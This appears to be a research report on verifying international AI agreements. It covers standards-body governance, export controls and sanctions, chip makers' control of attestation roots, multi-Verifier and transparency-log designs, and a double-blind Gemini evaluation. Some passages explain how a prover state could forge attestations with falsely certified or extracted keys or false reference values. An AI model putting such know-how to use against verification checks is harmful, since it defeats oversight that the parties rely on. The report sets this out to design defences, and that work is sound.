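The consortium tries to stop any single company from keeping control of a project. Microsoft, for example, wants to contribute OpenVMM, which already runs virtual machines on millions of machines in its Azure cloud. The consortium requires Microsoft to move the code to a neutral GitHub account, and in February 2026 Microsoft was still working out how.

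Outsiders can follow the technical council through its published minutes and recordings, but the board meets in private unless it decides otherwise. B could read the council's debate over a white paper without learning why the board refused to fund a project.

The consortium also tries to influence governments. In early 2026 it chose a Google Cloud employee to chair a new group on regulators and standards, with a vice-chair from JPMorgan Chase. By March it had responded to a NIST inquiry about the security of AI agents and a British one about AI and data privacy. A government that later relied on the consortium for neutral technical advice would be getting that advice from an association of vendors and their customers.

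### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has no members, and people take part as individuals, whoever employs them. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list or submit a draft for free. An official from state A's cyber agency would have the same formal standing as any other participant.

Working group chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" instead of holding a vote. Rough consensus means the group has considered every objection, even if it has not satisfied every objector. RFC 7282, Pete Resnick's 2014 explanation of the practice, argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus if the hundred arrived late and only repeated an objection the group had already answered.

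So state A could not win an argument by telling a hundred employees to join the mailing list, but one engineer from state B with a sound technical objection could hold up a document until the group dealt with it. The method depends heavily on the chairs' judgment, and it favours people whose employers let them spend years on one specification.

The IETF lists Kathleen Moriarty, Nancy Cam-Winget and Ned Smith as chairs of the attestation group and Deb Cooley as the area director who supervises them. When the group finishes a document, Cooley decides whether to send it to the steering group, which consists mainly of area directors. Any area director can hold a document back by raising a serious objection, which its authors then have to resolve.

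A nominating committee picks the area directors. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers with a record of recent participation, and no more than two may have the same employer. A company or state trying to pack the committee would need a large share of the volunteers, and the limit of two per employer would still apply.

Someone who thinks a group has ignored an objection can appeal to the chairs, then to the area director, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee of senior engineers. The Internet Society's trustees hear only complaints that the rules themselves are unfair. An appeal could help B if a chair had overlooked its engineer's argument, but not if the group had understood the argument and preferred something else.

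The authors of a document have more day-to-day influence than anyone, because they write the text that others react to. RFC 9334, the attestation architecture, gives these employers for its five authors:

| Author | Employer |
|---|---|
| Henk Birkholz | Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute |
| Dave Thaler | Microsoft |
| Michael Richardson | Sandelman Software Works, a Canadian consultancy |
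| Ned Smith | Intel |
| Wei Pan | Huawei |

Smith is both an author and a chair, although the group's two other chairs can judge consensus on anything he writes. The same few people also worked on the later documents. Birkholz co-wrote CoRIM, the draft format for reference values, and Richardson wrote the draft on reporting a machine's location. A and B would probably do best to pay one or two experienced authors to work on any features they want.

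They could also try to widen the group's scope. Its charter excludes formats for appraisal policy, which the two states would need to share. Engineers from both states could propose a new charter, but the steering group would have to approve it after public comment, and other participants might see no reason to take on the work.

### Who runs ZKProof?

ZKProof has had five committees since May 2023. The Standards Committee oversees specifications, the Editors maintain the Community Reference, and the Events team organises workshops. The Executive team looks after money and administration, and the Steering Committee reviews the organisation's progress.

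According to ZKProof, each committee revises its own list of core members and elects its chair by majority, without a vote by any wider membership. The committees check one another through overlapping membership. The Executive team must include at least three people from the Steering Committee and one from each other committee, and the Steering Committee sends one or two observers to follow each team's work.

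ZKProof is looking for volunteers, so an expert from state A or B could join a working group, but would need the existing members' agreement to sit on a committee. Under its charter, ZKProof aims for consensus "where possible" and a fair account of conflicting views otherwise. The charter has no voting rule for settling disputes, so an expert who lost a dispute would have less basis for an appeal than at the IETF.

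ZKProof's Steering Committee includes well-known academic cryptographers such as Dan Boneh, Ran Canetti and Alessandro Chiesa. The executive director, Jonathan Rouach, also runs QEDIT, a ZKProof partner that sells privacy technology.

The ZKProof website lists 37 partners. Most work in blockchain, such as the Ethereum Foundation, the Zcash Foundation and Matter Labs, but the list also includes Google, Microsoft, Deloitte and the bank ING. Some of these partners may no longer be active, since the list still includes Novi, a digital wallet that Meta closed in 2022.

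In one respect, these backers' needs are closer to a treaty's than the cloud industry's are. A blockchain has to be secure even if the person submitting a proof is lying and has a great deal to gain, whereas a cloud customer usually trusts the provider's staff not to open the server and attack the chip.

### What may a regime copy, change and publish?

If A and B disliked a body's decision, they could copy its work and develop it without that body, as far as the licence allowed. Code and ZKProof's documents are easy to reuse in this way. The IETF's text is harder to reuse, despite the IETF's openness.

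| Material | May the states copy it? | May they publish a changed version? | What covers patents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of RFCs and IETF drafts | Yes, whole or in unaltered extracts, and in translation | Only with permission | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know their employers hold, but need not license them on any particular terms |
| Code inside RFCs | Yes | Yes, under a BSD licence | The same disclosure rule |
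| The consortium's projects | Yes | Yes, on conditions that vary by project | Depends on the licence |
| ZKProof's documents | Yes | Yes, with credit | Contributors must disclose their patents; licences should be reasonable and non-discriminatory |

The restriction on IETF text matters because several documents the states would want are unfinished. The states would need permission to revise the CoRIM draft and publish it as an annex to the treaty, either from the IETF Trust, which manages the rights, or from the authors, who keep their own copyright. They could write a profile without permission, because a profile is a new document that only refers to the RFC.

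The consortium's charter sets no common licence for code. Veraison, which supplies parts for building a Verifier, uses the Apache 2.0 licence, under which contributors also license any of their patents that their contributions would infringe. The Open Enclave SDK uses the MIT licence, which does not mention patents. Gramine uses the LGPL, so anyone who distributes a modified copy must also provide its source code. That requirement would add no burden in a treaty, because B would refuse any program from A that came without its source.

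The consortium's charter gives the Linux Foundation or an affiliate the trademarks connected with the consortium's projects or with any conformance-testing programme. A and B could copy Veraison's code and run it as they liked, but they would have to follow the foundation's trademark policy if they wanted to keep the name. Choosing a new name instead would be a minor inconvenience.

Patents are less of an obstacle for states than for companies. ZKProof requires patent disclosure from anyone who contributes to its Community Reference or submits a proposal, but only encourages others to report patents they know about. A patent holder who never took part could therefore later demand royalties. However, the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property let governments authorise public, non-commercial use of a patented invention without the owner's consent if they pay adequate compensation,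 so a hidden patent could make verification more expensive but probably could not stop it.

### Chinese companies already take part

Five of the sixteen companies that founded the Confidential Computing Consortium in October 2019 were Chinese, according to the Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019). Alibaba and Huawei joined as Premier members, and Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent joined as General members. The United States had put Huawei under export restrictions five months earlier.

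Of those five, only Huawei now has its own board seat, according to the leadership page. TikTok, the video app that ByteDance created, also has one. Alibaba no longer has a seat, but neither do two Western founders, Arm and Red Hat, so politics may not be the reason.

Huawei and TikTok also hold seats on the technical council, and they have contributed technical work as well as votes. Mingshen Sun of TikTok and Rene Kolga of Google wrote the consortium's clean-room blueprint, which the council approved in mid-2026. In the spring, the consortium presented ManaTEE, TikTok's open-source clean room, and Huawei's Kunpeng AI, which extends TEEs from the main processor to AI accelerators.

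Huawei's work is more relevant to an AI agreement. If state A is China, many of the chips in its data centres will come from Huawei and other Chinese makers, and state B will need software that can interpret the attestation evidence those chips produce. A Huawei engineer is well placed to notice when a specification is written as if every processor came from Intel or AMD.

In ZKProof, Chinese companies are much less visible. None of the five Chinese founders of the consortium is among its listed partners.

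Joint work of this kind shows that engineers from rival states can agree on text, but it is weaker evidence that their governments would accept the result. Huawei sent Wei Pan to the IETF because it sells equipment around the world and benefits from common standards. Neither the Chinese nor the US government has promised to rely on RFC 9334.

### Do export controls stop American engineers from working with Huawei?

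American export controls mostly do not restrict standards work, but making that clear took five years of revisions. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to send Huawei any goods, software or technical information covered by the Export Administration Regulations.

The IETF's legal entity, IETF LLC, responded within two weeks. In *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019), its chair, Jason Livingood, wrote that the regulations were "largely inapplicable" because the IETF works in public and publishes its output free of charge. The IETF changed none of its practices. Livingood also acknowledged that the organisation is based in the United States and must obey American law.

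Many companies were more cautious. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), American firms stopped sharing information in standards bodies where listed companies were present, and the bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One organisation expected its lawyers to forbid it from attending any meeting that a listed company might join.

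The bureau, which is the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, loosened the rules in steps. In 2020 it let companies share low-level technology with Huawei in recognised standards organisations. In 2022 it extended this to many other listed companies. In July 2024 it took standards work out of the regulations altogether, whoever else is in the room, if the work meets two conditions:

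- The technology or software is uncontrolled, or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or falls within certain categories of cryptography.
- The work concerns a published standard, or the people doing it intend to publish the result.

Some details of the 2024 rule suit an AI agreement well. The older definition covered only standards "with which compliance is not mandatory", but the bureau deleted those words, so a treaty could make a standard compulsory and the exemption would still apply. The rule also covers work on existing standards and the testing of products against them, which B's laboratories would need to do.

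The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* interprets the rule as also covering the exchange of information about security flaws and "plugfests", private sessions in which competing manufacturers connect their products to find out why they do not work together. A plugfest for American and Chinese servers would be a sensible early step towards a shared Verifier.

The exemption would not cover a secret protocol written by two governments, because they would not intend to publish it. The text can be sold, but only if any interested person can buy it. The Linux Foundation advises participants to keep records, such as minutes, that show they intend to publish.

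The exemption also does not cover everything B's engineers might want to discuss. The United States controls the technology for developing advanced AI chips on national security grounds. An Nvidia engineer could discuss the format of a GPU's signed report with a colleague from Huawei, but could not use the exemption to hand over the design of the circuit that signs it. The exemption does not cover hardware either, so sending Huawei a server to test would be a separate legal question.

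Software that its developers publish for anyone to use, without restricting further distribution, is generally outside the export regulations too. That covers most of the consortium's code. In September 2025 the bureau extended Entity List controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026. Standards work that meets the two conditions stays outside the regulations whether or not the ownership rule is in force.

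The bureau made the exemption because it concluded that losing influence over standards would harm national security more than letting rivals see some low-level technology. It feared that other countries would otherwise write their own standards and that American companies would have to follow them. A later administration could decide differently, so an agreement should commit each state to keeping such work legal while the agreement is in force.

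### Sanctions are stricter than export controls

American sanctions are a separate system, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). They prohibit most dealings with people and organisations on a blacklist, and with any company at least half owned by those on the list. A company on the Entity List, such as Huawei, does not automatically fall under these sanctions.

Publishing the work gives much less protection here. In the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), the foundation explains that many sanctions apply even to public technology and that a developer can break them without knowing it. OFAC has not said clearly how they affect open-source software or standards, so the foundation's advice is its own interpretation:

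- A developer may receive an unsolicited correction from a sanctioned company, improve it and use it, because existing source code probably counts as "informational material".
- Discussing the correction with its author could count as providing a service, which is forbidden.
- Accepting code that makes a sanctioned company's processor work with the project would probably be a problem, even if an intermediary submitted it.
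- Signing a contributor agreement with a sanctioned company is forbidden.

Suppose the United States sanctioned the company that makes A's chips. The shared Verifier would need code to read those chips' evidence, but its American maintainers probably could not accept that code or ask the chip maker's engineers what a field meant. This would be a serious difficulty for a verification regime, because checking A would depend on that work.

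Maintainers can lose their roles suddenly, as happened with Linux, the operating system kernel that most servers run. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior developers, removed a group of Russians from the list of maintainers. In the patch, he cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". It's FOSS reported that more than ten people lost their roles. According to The Insider, when others objected, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, defended the decision and pointed to the sanctions on Russia.

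The removed developers lost their authority over parts of the kernel and their standing in its community, but they kept access to the code. Anyone in Russia can still download, change and use Linux, and the Russians' earlier contributions remain available to everyone else. A state treated similarly under an AI agreement would keep its copy of the shared software but lose its say in the official version. If the other state then installed an update, the two would be running different checks.

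Moving an organisation abroad helps only partly. RISC-V International, which manages an open design for processor instructions, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members who worried about trade restrictions. But American sanctions apply to American citizens and companies wherever they work, so a Swiss project with American maintainers would have many of the same problems. A better remedy is a general licence from OFAC, which would give standing permission for verification work. A treaty could require each state to grant similar permission under its own law.

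Chinese law also affects joint work. Since September 2021, it has required makers of network products to report security flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Late that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source tool, and told its maintainers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly to the ministry. If Chinese companies help to maintain a shared Verifier, B should expect China's government to hear of some flaws before the public does. China may suspect the same of American companies and intelligence agencies. The agreement could require anyone who finds a flaw to tell both states at once.

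### China's parallel standards

China has its own standards for most of the same functions. Its Trusted Cryptography Module performs the same functions as a TPM but uses Chinese cryptographic methods. China published a national standard on the basic security of TEEs in 2022 and another on a general framework for confidential computing in 2025. Both are recommended rather than legally required, although Chinese regulators and state customers can insist on them.

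The clearest technical difference is in the cryptography. American and European systems mostly sign with methods such as ECDSA and hash with SHA-256. Chinese rules favour a national family that includes SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashing. A Verifier that supported only the American methods could not check an SM2 signature, and a model's SM3 hash would not match the SHA-256 hash of an identical copy.

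In an earlier dispute over standards, China announced in 2003 that all wireless networking equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, its own security standard. The encryption method was secret, and only a small number of Chinese companies had it, so foreign manufacturers would have had to cooperate with one of them. After American protests, China postponed the requirement in 2004. A secret method would be a more serious problem for an inspecting state than for a manufacturer, because the state could not tell whether a signature made with it was secure.

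China has since published the SM methods, and ISO has standardized SM2 and SM3. The current TPM specification supports both alongside the Western methods. In 2021, Paul Yang of China's Ant Group wrote RFC 8998, which describes how to use the SM methods in TLS. It carries a notice that the IETF does not endorse this use, but two companies that follow the RFC can still connect to each other.

A and B could use the same approach. RFC 9711, the format for attestation tokens, leaves the choice of cryptographic methods to its users, so a joint profile could require every machine to sign its evidence twice, once with each state's preferred method. A forger would have to break both methods, so neither state would have to trust the other's. The testing body would publish two hashes for each approved model. Messages would be longer, there would be more code to review, and some existing chips could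 not produce the second signature in hardware.

Differences in definitions could cause more trouble than differences in mathematics, because software does not detect differences in definitions. A Chinese certificate that a product contains a TEE would use the national standard's definition of a TEE, which may not match the consortium's. Negotiators would need to compare the two sets of requirements clause by clause.

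## Who controls the keys and reference values that decide whether an attestation passes?

Chip makers control most of these keys and reference values. Intel, AMD and Nvidia each certify the signing keys in their own chips, decide which certificates to revoke, and publish the expected values for their own firmware. Even if state B adopted every finished IETF document, it would still have to trust root keys that belong to these three American companies.

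Nvidia controls its reference values even when it publishes them in an open format. Some are in CoRIM, an unfinished IETF format that anyone can write software to read. But Nvidia signs the files under its own three-level certificate chain, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. B can confirm that the values came from Nvidia, but still has to decide whether to trust Nvidia that they are correct.

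### One attestation, traced to its roots

Suppose A serves the March model on a server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia GPUs, and B runs its own Verifier.

1. B sends a nonce. The processor signs a quote covering the nonce and the virtual machine's measurements, and each GPU signs a report on its firmware and driver.
2. The Verifier checks the signatures. It follows the certificate for each key up to a root certificate, which belongs to Intel for the processor and to Nvidia for the GPUs. These roots are its trust anchors.
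3. The Verifier checks that neither company has revoked a certificate. Intel publishes lists that B can download. Nvidia runs a service that reports the status of one certificate at a time, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*. Each query identifies the certificate, so Nvidia could learn which GPU B is checking and when.
4. The Verifier compares the measurements with reference values. Nvidia supplies those for the GPU's driver and firmware, and Intel publishes which of its firmware versions are up to date. The two states supply only the values for the serving program and the weights.
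5. The Verifier applies B's policy and signs the result.

With an AMD processor, the chain ends at AMD's root instead of Intel's. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, describes the same arrangement for both companies.

| Chip maker | Source of certificates and revocations | Source of expected values for its firmware | Who can run the Verifier |
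|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Intel's Provisioning Certification Service | The same service | Intel, through its Trust Authority, or anyone with Intel's verification software |
| AMD | AMD's Key Distribution Service | AMD's security bulletins | The customer or a cloud provider |
| Nvidia | Nvidia Device Identity Services | Nvidia's RIM Service | Nvidia, through its Remote Attestation Service, or anyone with its local verification software |

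B would do best to avoid the makers' own Verifiers. In Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, the company's attestation service receives the evidence, fetches the reference values and returns a signed result. Nvidia would therefore supply the GPU's certificate, the expected values and the verdict. Intel offers its Trust Authority free to customers who use TEEs on Microsoft's, Google's or IBM's cloud but does not support customers elsewhere, so the service would not cover data centres that A runs itself.

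Even with its own Verifier, B could match every reference value without knowing what the values cover. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user who could list every step of the GPU check asked what the driver values covered.

The two states also can't simply replace the makers' keys with their own. Nvidia (2026) does not support other parties' attestation certificates for the separate security chips it calls external roots of trust.

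### What if a company withdraws its service?

On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the attestation service that checked evidence from older SGX processors, many of which it no longer maintained. It had told customers to move to the Trust Authority or to a newer system that lets them check evidence themselves. Intel also set an October 2025 end date for two old versions of the interface that supplies its certificates, then extended it to 30 April 2026, as the forum moderator Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*. These were ordinary product decisions with plenty of notice, but a treaty might have to last much longer than either product.

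B can partly protect itself by keeping copies of Intel's certificates and revocation lists. If Intel closed its services, A's chips would still sign evidence, and B could verify the signatures with its saved certificates. But revocation lists expire, and an old list would not include keys stolen since Intel issued it. The agreement should therefore specify how long B may rely on its last list and what the two states do after that.

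Revocation could do more damage than a closure. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells customers that a driver whose reference values Nvidia has revoked is "no longer usable" and that they must switch versions. If Nvidia revoked the driver in A's data centres, every GPU using it would fail attestation that day, and A could not install a replacement until both states had reviewed it. Treaty policy should therefore treat a revoked driver differently from an unexpected measurement, because only an unexpected measurement suggests that A has changed something.

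### What if a company signs falsely?

If A persuaded or ordered Intel to certify a key that A holds in ordinary software, A could write quotes for a machine that doesn't exist, and B's Verifier would accept them. Each quote would contain B's nonce and the measurements of the approved program, and A could use the quotes to authenticate receipts that give the March model's hash.

With a false reference value, a genuine chip would report its firmware accurately, but the firmware would contain a back door and its hash would be on the approved list.

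ANSSI puts manufacturers, their suppliers and anyone who can coerce them in one category of attacker, and notes that chip makers explicitly exclude this category from the threats they defend against. Governments can coerce companies in their territory. If A is the United States and B is China, the US government has authority over all three companies whose roots China must accept. If A is China and uses Nvidia's GPUs, China has to worry that the US government could order Nvidia to revoke certificates for machines that comply. If China uses Huawei's chips instead, the United States has to accept roots from a company under China's control.

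Published physical attacks have compromised attestation keys on current hardware, and a prover that owns the machines has the time and privacy to attempt such attacks. With one extracted key, A could forge quotes without Intel's knowledge, just as it could if Intel had given it a false certificate. Intel could revoke the key only after someone discovered the extraction. ANSSI's paper says that extracting keys can void "all guarantees provided by remote attestation".

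*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reaches a similar conclusion. It says attestations from trusted hardware in an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state, and suggests adding measurements from outside the machines and enclosures that prevent or record tampering. Some designs do not rely on mutually trusted chips.

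### How cloud providers entered the trust boundary

If A rents machines from a cloud company, B must also consider that company's role. In May 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium's technical council discussed how cloud providers became involved in attestation. With early SGX, a customer attested one program, and the provider could often stay largely outside the process. A confidential virtual machine also needs firmware, which the provider usually supplies. Evidence, endorsements and reference values may now come from the provider as well as from the makers of the processor and GPU.

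Google, for example, manages the firmware in its confidential virtual machines and signs a statement that customers can use to check that the firmware is genuine, according to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*. B can use the statement to confirm that the firmware is Google's, but also needs to know what the firmware does, because it could misreport everything that loads after it.

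ANSSI concluded in October 2025 that attesting every step of start-up was "impossible to perform on current cloud offerings for confidential VMs". It found several gaps:

- Providers often don't let customers review the initial firmware or change it.
- Customers cannot always sign the bootloader or kernel with their own certificate.
- The code of the virtual TPM, which stores the start-up measurements, is not available for review, and some providers run it outside the protected virtual machine.
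- Checks usually stop once the operating system has started, before the application loads.

A dishonest administrator could use any of these gaps to insert code. The host can also add memory pages after the processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents, and the hash will not change. The approved code therefore has to refuse to run anything it has not verified.

ANSSI says customers with expert engineers can already close these gaps on "bare-metal" machines, which they control without a cloud provider's software. That would help B if A served the model from its own data centre and agreed to use firmware both states had read. But ANSSI recommends bare metal to customers who control the building and want to keep others out, whereas here the building would be controlled by A, the party B is checking.

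Nathaniel McCallum of AMD presented the Portable Machine Image as a response to ANSSI's finding in the same talk where he demonstrated the 12,000-line firmware to the consortium. The customer, not the cloud provider, chooses the firmware and packages it with exact instructions for starting the virtual machine on each type of platform. Any compatible hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) follows those instructions, so the same image gives the same measurement on every cloud. In McCallum's demonstration, a virtual machine started in about 300 milliseconds.

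Under a treaty, A and B would choose the image together. They would need one reference value for the firmware instead of one for each cloud provider and update, and McCallum's firmware is short enough for both sides to read. ANSSI also recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get an identical file. B could then calculate the expected hash itself instead of accepting one from A or a vendor.

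Cloud companies would first have to support Portable Machine Image, and participants at the talk were still discussing how the largest ones might do so. The format does not change the chip makers' role, because the processor that measures the image still signs with a key that AMD or Intel has certified.

### Would several Verifiers help?

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, is mainly about dividing appraisal among several Verifiers, because one Verifier may lack the information to appraise every part of a complex server. Deshpande, Zhang and their colleagues work for Arm, Huawei and Fraunhofer SIT. The details here come from their May text, which they revised in October.

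In the draft's hierarchical pattern, a Lead Verifier splits up the evidence, sends the processor's part to one Verifier and the GPU's part to another, and combines their results. In the cascaded pattern, the evidence passes along a chain of Verifiers, and each appraises the part it is able to process.

Both patterns assume that each Verifier trusts the other Verifiers it deals with. If A's Verifier appraised the processor and B's appraised the GPU, A could approve its own altered processor. And if A ran the Lead Verifier, it could misreport B's findings when combining the results. Deshpande and colleagues call a compromised Lead Verifier a "single point of failure". They recommend that Verifiers attest to each other and sign their partial results, which would at least let B prove what its own Verifier had reported.

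Splitting the evidence does benefit A, because no single Verifier needs to see all of it. This makes it harder for anyone to build a complete profile of A's machines.

*Handling multiple verifiers in RATS architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal, suits rivals better. It has the Relying Party combine results from several Verifiers, because a Verifier may behave inconsistently. The draft has expired, but A and B could still use the idea. Each state would run its own Verifier on the same complete evidence, and a machine would pass only if both approved it. If they disagreed, a dispute panel could rerun the appraisal with the same evidence, reference values and policy to find which Verifier was wrong. A would have to let B's Verifier process the evidence, perhaps inside a TEE that hides the details from B's staff.

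Two Verifiers that accept the same roots will also accept the same forged quote. To prevent that, the states would have to share control of what the Verifiers rely on. A's and B's Verifiers could be set to accept a root certificate, a chip's key or a set of reference values only if both governments had signed it. The IETF attestation group has unfinished drafts of a format for lists of trust anchors (CoTS) and a format for requesting endorsements and reference values (CoSERV).

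B's best protection would be a jointly signed list of the chip keys that inspectors had collected. If Intel later certified a key that A held in software, the certificate would be valid, but the quote would fail because the key was not on the list. The list would not protect B if A extracted a listed key, or if the manufacturer had kept copies of the private keys.

Removing a key from the list is harder to arrange than adding one. If removal needs both states' signatures, A can keep a stolen key in use by refusing to sign. If B can remove keys alone, it can make any of A's machines fail attestation. One compromise would be to let either state suspend a key. The suspension would trigger an inspection but would not count as a violation.

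The consortium's way of governing Verifiers could help with routine administration, but it suits companies better than rival states, because a bank's board can overrule the people who run its Verifier and no one has that authority over both A and B. So their agreement would have to specify who may change the policy, who holds the key that signs results, and who may read the records.

### Could public logs expose a false signature?

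Websites have faced a similar problem. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, created a false certificate for Google, which someone used to intercept the email of people in Iran. Google's engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs. Chrome and Safari now reject website certificates that lack proof of logging, so an attacker generally can't use a false one without leaving a public record.

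The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, so proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes besides the root. If the operator showed A and B different versions of the log, A and B could detect the difference by comparing roots.

A and B could require chip makers to log every certificate, revocation and set of reference values, and have their Verifiers reject anything not in the log. Nvidia could not then secretly give A a file that approved altered firmware. But the approval would appear in the log as one hash among many, and a certificate for a key held in software would look like one for a real chip. B would still have to examine the firmware and compare the logged keys with the chips its inspectors had seen. The log would mainly deter a company that feared discovery and preserve evidence in case someone became suspicious later.

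Chip makers might object that the log would reveal how many chips they produce. They could log a hash of each certificate instead, but the number of entries would still reveal the total unless they added dummy entries. No title on the IETF attestation group's November list of active drafts mentions a log, so the states would probably have to adapt the logging system used for website certificates.

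### Would open hardware remove the chip maker?

An open chip design would let B's engineers look for back doors before anyone made the chip. At the May workshop, Quintus Kilbourn of the blockchain research organization Flashbots outlined how to create open-source hardware that is easier to inspect for vulnerabilities.

Someone would still have to put a secret key in each chip and certify it. With an open design, the two states could do this together at a site they both guard, so no company would hold the root key. They would still have to check the factory's work and guard the finished chips.

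A small open security chip installed beside an Nvidia GPU would still depend on the GPU's own reports about itself, so B would have to trust Nvidia about the part of the server that runs the model.

### How states share passport keys

Rival states already exchange trust anchors through the Public Key Directory of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The chip in an electronic passport contains data signed by the issuing country. A border officer's computer verifies the signature with a signing certificate, traces that certificate to the country's root, and checks that the country has not revoked the signing certificate.

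The directory dates from 2007 and had 110 participants in June 2026, according to ICAO (2026). If the participants exchanged certificates in pairs instead, they would need 5,995 arrangements. ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Iran among the participants. Participants nominate the 15 members of the governing board, and ICAO's council appoints them. ICAO listed China and the United States on the board in 2026.

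Each participant has to deliver its root certificate by a secure diplomatic route and then deposit it in a formal ceremony. ICAO accepts a diplomatic pouch, or an email if the recipient checks the certificate separately, for example against a printed hash sent by diplomatic mail. ICAO held 24 ceremonies in 2025, 13 of them with a representative present in Montreal. It also publishes a list of root certificates, which had 536 entries from 95 issuers at the end of that year. A and B could use the same procedure to exchange the keys of their testing bodies and inspectors.

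Companies operate the directory under contract. Bundesdruckerei, which the German government owns, ran it for ten years, according to its *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026). Netrust, a Singapore company, has taken over and will run it until 2031, according to Netrust (2026). The system has sites in Montreal, Singapore and Amsterdam.

ICAO's Public Key Directory (PKD) was fairly cheap to set up. By September 2005, five countries had advanced $800,000 to cover ICAO's expenses through the first year of operation, according to ICAO (2005). The full cost was higher, because the contractor had to finance the system's development and recover the money, with interest, from participants' fees. In 2026, a new participant pays $15,900 to register and $18,421.85 a year, under ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026). ICAO's budget for the year is $771,400, and 104 active participants paying the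 operator's fee of $11,212.50 would add about $1.17 million, bringing the total to roughly $1.9 million.

The comparison with AI attestation fails in an important way, because each state signs only its own passports. A border officer in B wants to know whether A issued a passport, and A is the authority on that. If A gives a spy a passport in a false name, the signature is valid and the directory has worked as intended. But when B checks an AI data centre, it wants to know whether A is telling the truth about a machine, and A's signature is no evidence of that. B has to rely on the key that the chip maker uses to certify chips in many countries.

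A directory for AI verification could store chip makers' roots, revocation lists and jointly signed reference values, and a neutral operator could keep it running if one state withdrew. Two states would save little work by using it, since they have only one pair of lists to exchange, but it would become more useful as other countries joined. It would also need stricter rules than ICAO's on what it accepts. ICAO does not regulate certificates, and since 2021 it has stored some that deviate slightly from its specifications alongside conforming ones. Under an AI agreement, someone would have to decide whether to reject such a certificate, and the machine that depended on it would fail attestation in the meantime.

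## What have AI verification trials and treaty designs taken from this work?

AI verification trials have used the IETF's vocabulary and token format, mainly because cloud and chip companies had already built them into products. Vendors still supply the keys, reference values and policies. Treaty designers have taken less from the standards bodies. One detailed design for rival states uses no attestation by the inspected machines and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a later option.

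### Testing Gemini without sharing the questions or the weights

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its Gemini models without showing Google their questions or receiving the model's weights. Evaluators who use a company's ordinary interface reveal their questions to the company, and the questions can accidentally end up in training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen its test questions to a student who has peeked at an exam.

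The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first evaluation, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the open-source software that coordinated the exchange, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

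Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party starts a virtual machine in a TEE. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each party asks the machine for a signed hash of its software and compares the hash with the value it expects.
3. Google sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, over encrypted connections that end inside the TEE.
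4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out trade secrets if the software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both parties approve, the machine runs the code and releases the result to whichever of them they have chosen.

| | Could Google DeepMind see it? | Could the evaluator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
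| Prompts and responses | No | Yes |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | Only part of it |

The machine had an Intel processor with TDX and one Nvidia H100 GPU, and ran in Google Cloud's Confidential Space. AVERI's staff graded the responses themselves.

The main result of the test that Trask and colleagues describe is that the parties were willing to put real secrets into the machine. Legal agreements and code review caused more delay than the hardware did. The paper reports no scores, and its figure of less than 5% for computing overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from this test.

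AVERI had to accept some gaps. Google's engineers found it too difficult to rebuild Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Nobody outside Google can reproduce the exact operating system image, because each build needs a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

A TEE is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together. In this test, Google was the cloud provider, the owner of the model, and the judge of the evidence. AVERI could reasonably accept this arrangement from a company with a reputation and contracts to protect, but state B could not accept it from state A.

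The attestation used IETF specifications. Google Cloud describes the service behind Confidential Space using the roles defined in RFC 9334, with Google as the Verifier. The service issues results as Entity Attestation Tokens under the passport model. Each token names a profile that Google wrote, as a sample from Google Cloud shows. Nvidia returns its GPU results in the same token format, which RFC 9711 defines. B's software could therefore parse the tokens, but B would be relying on Google's reference values and verdict.

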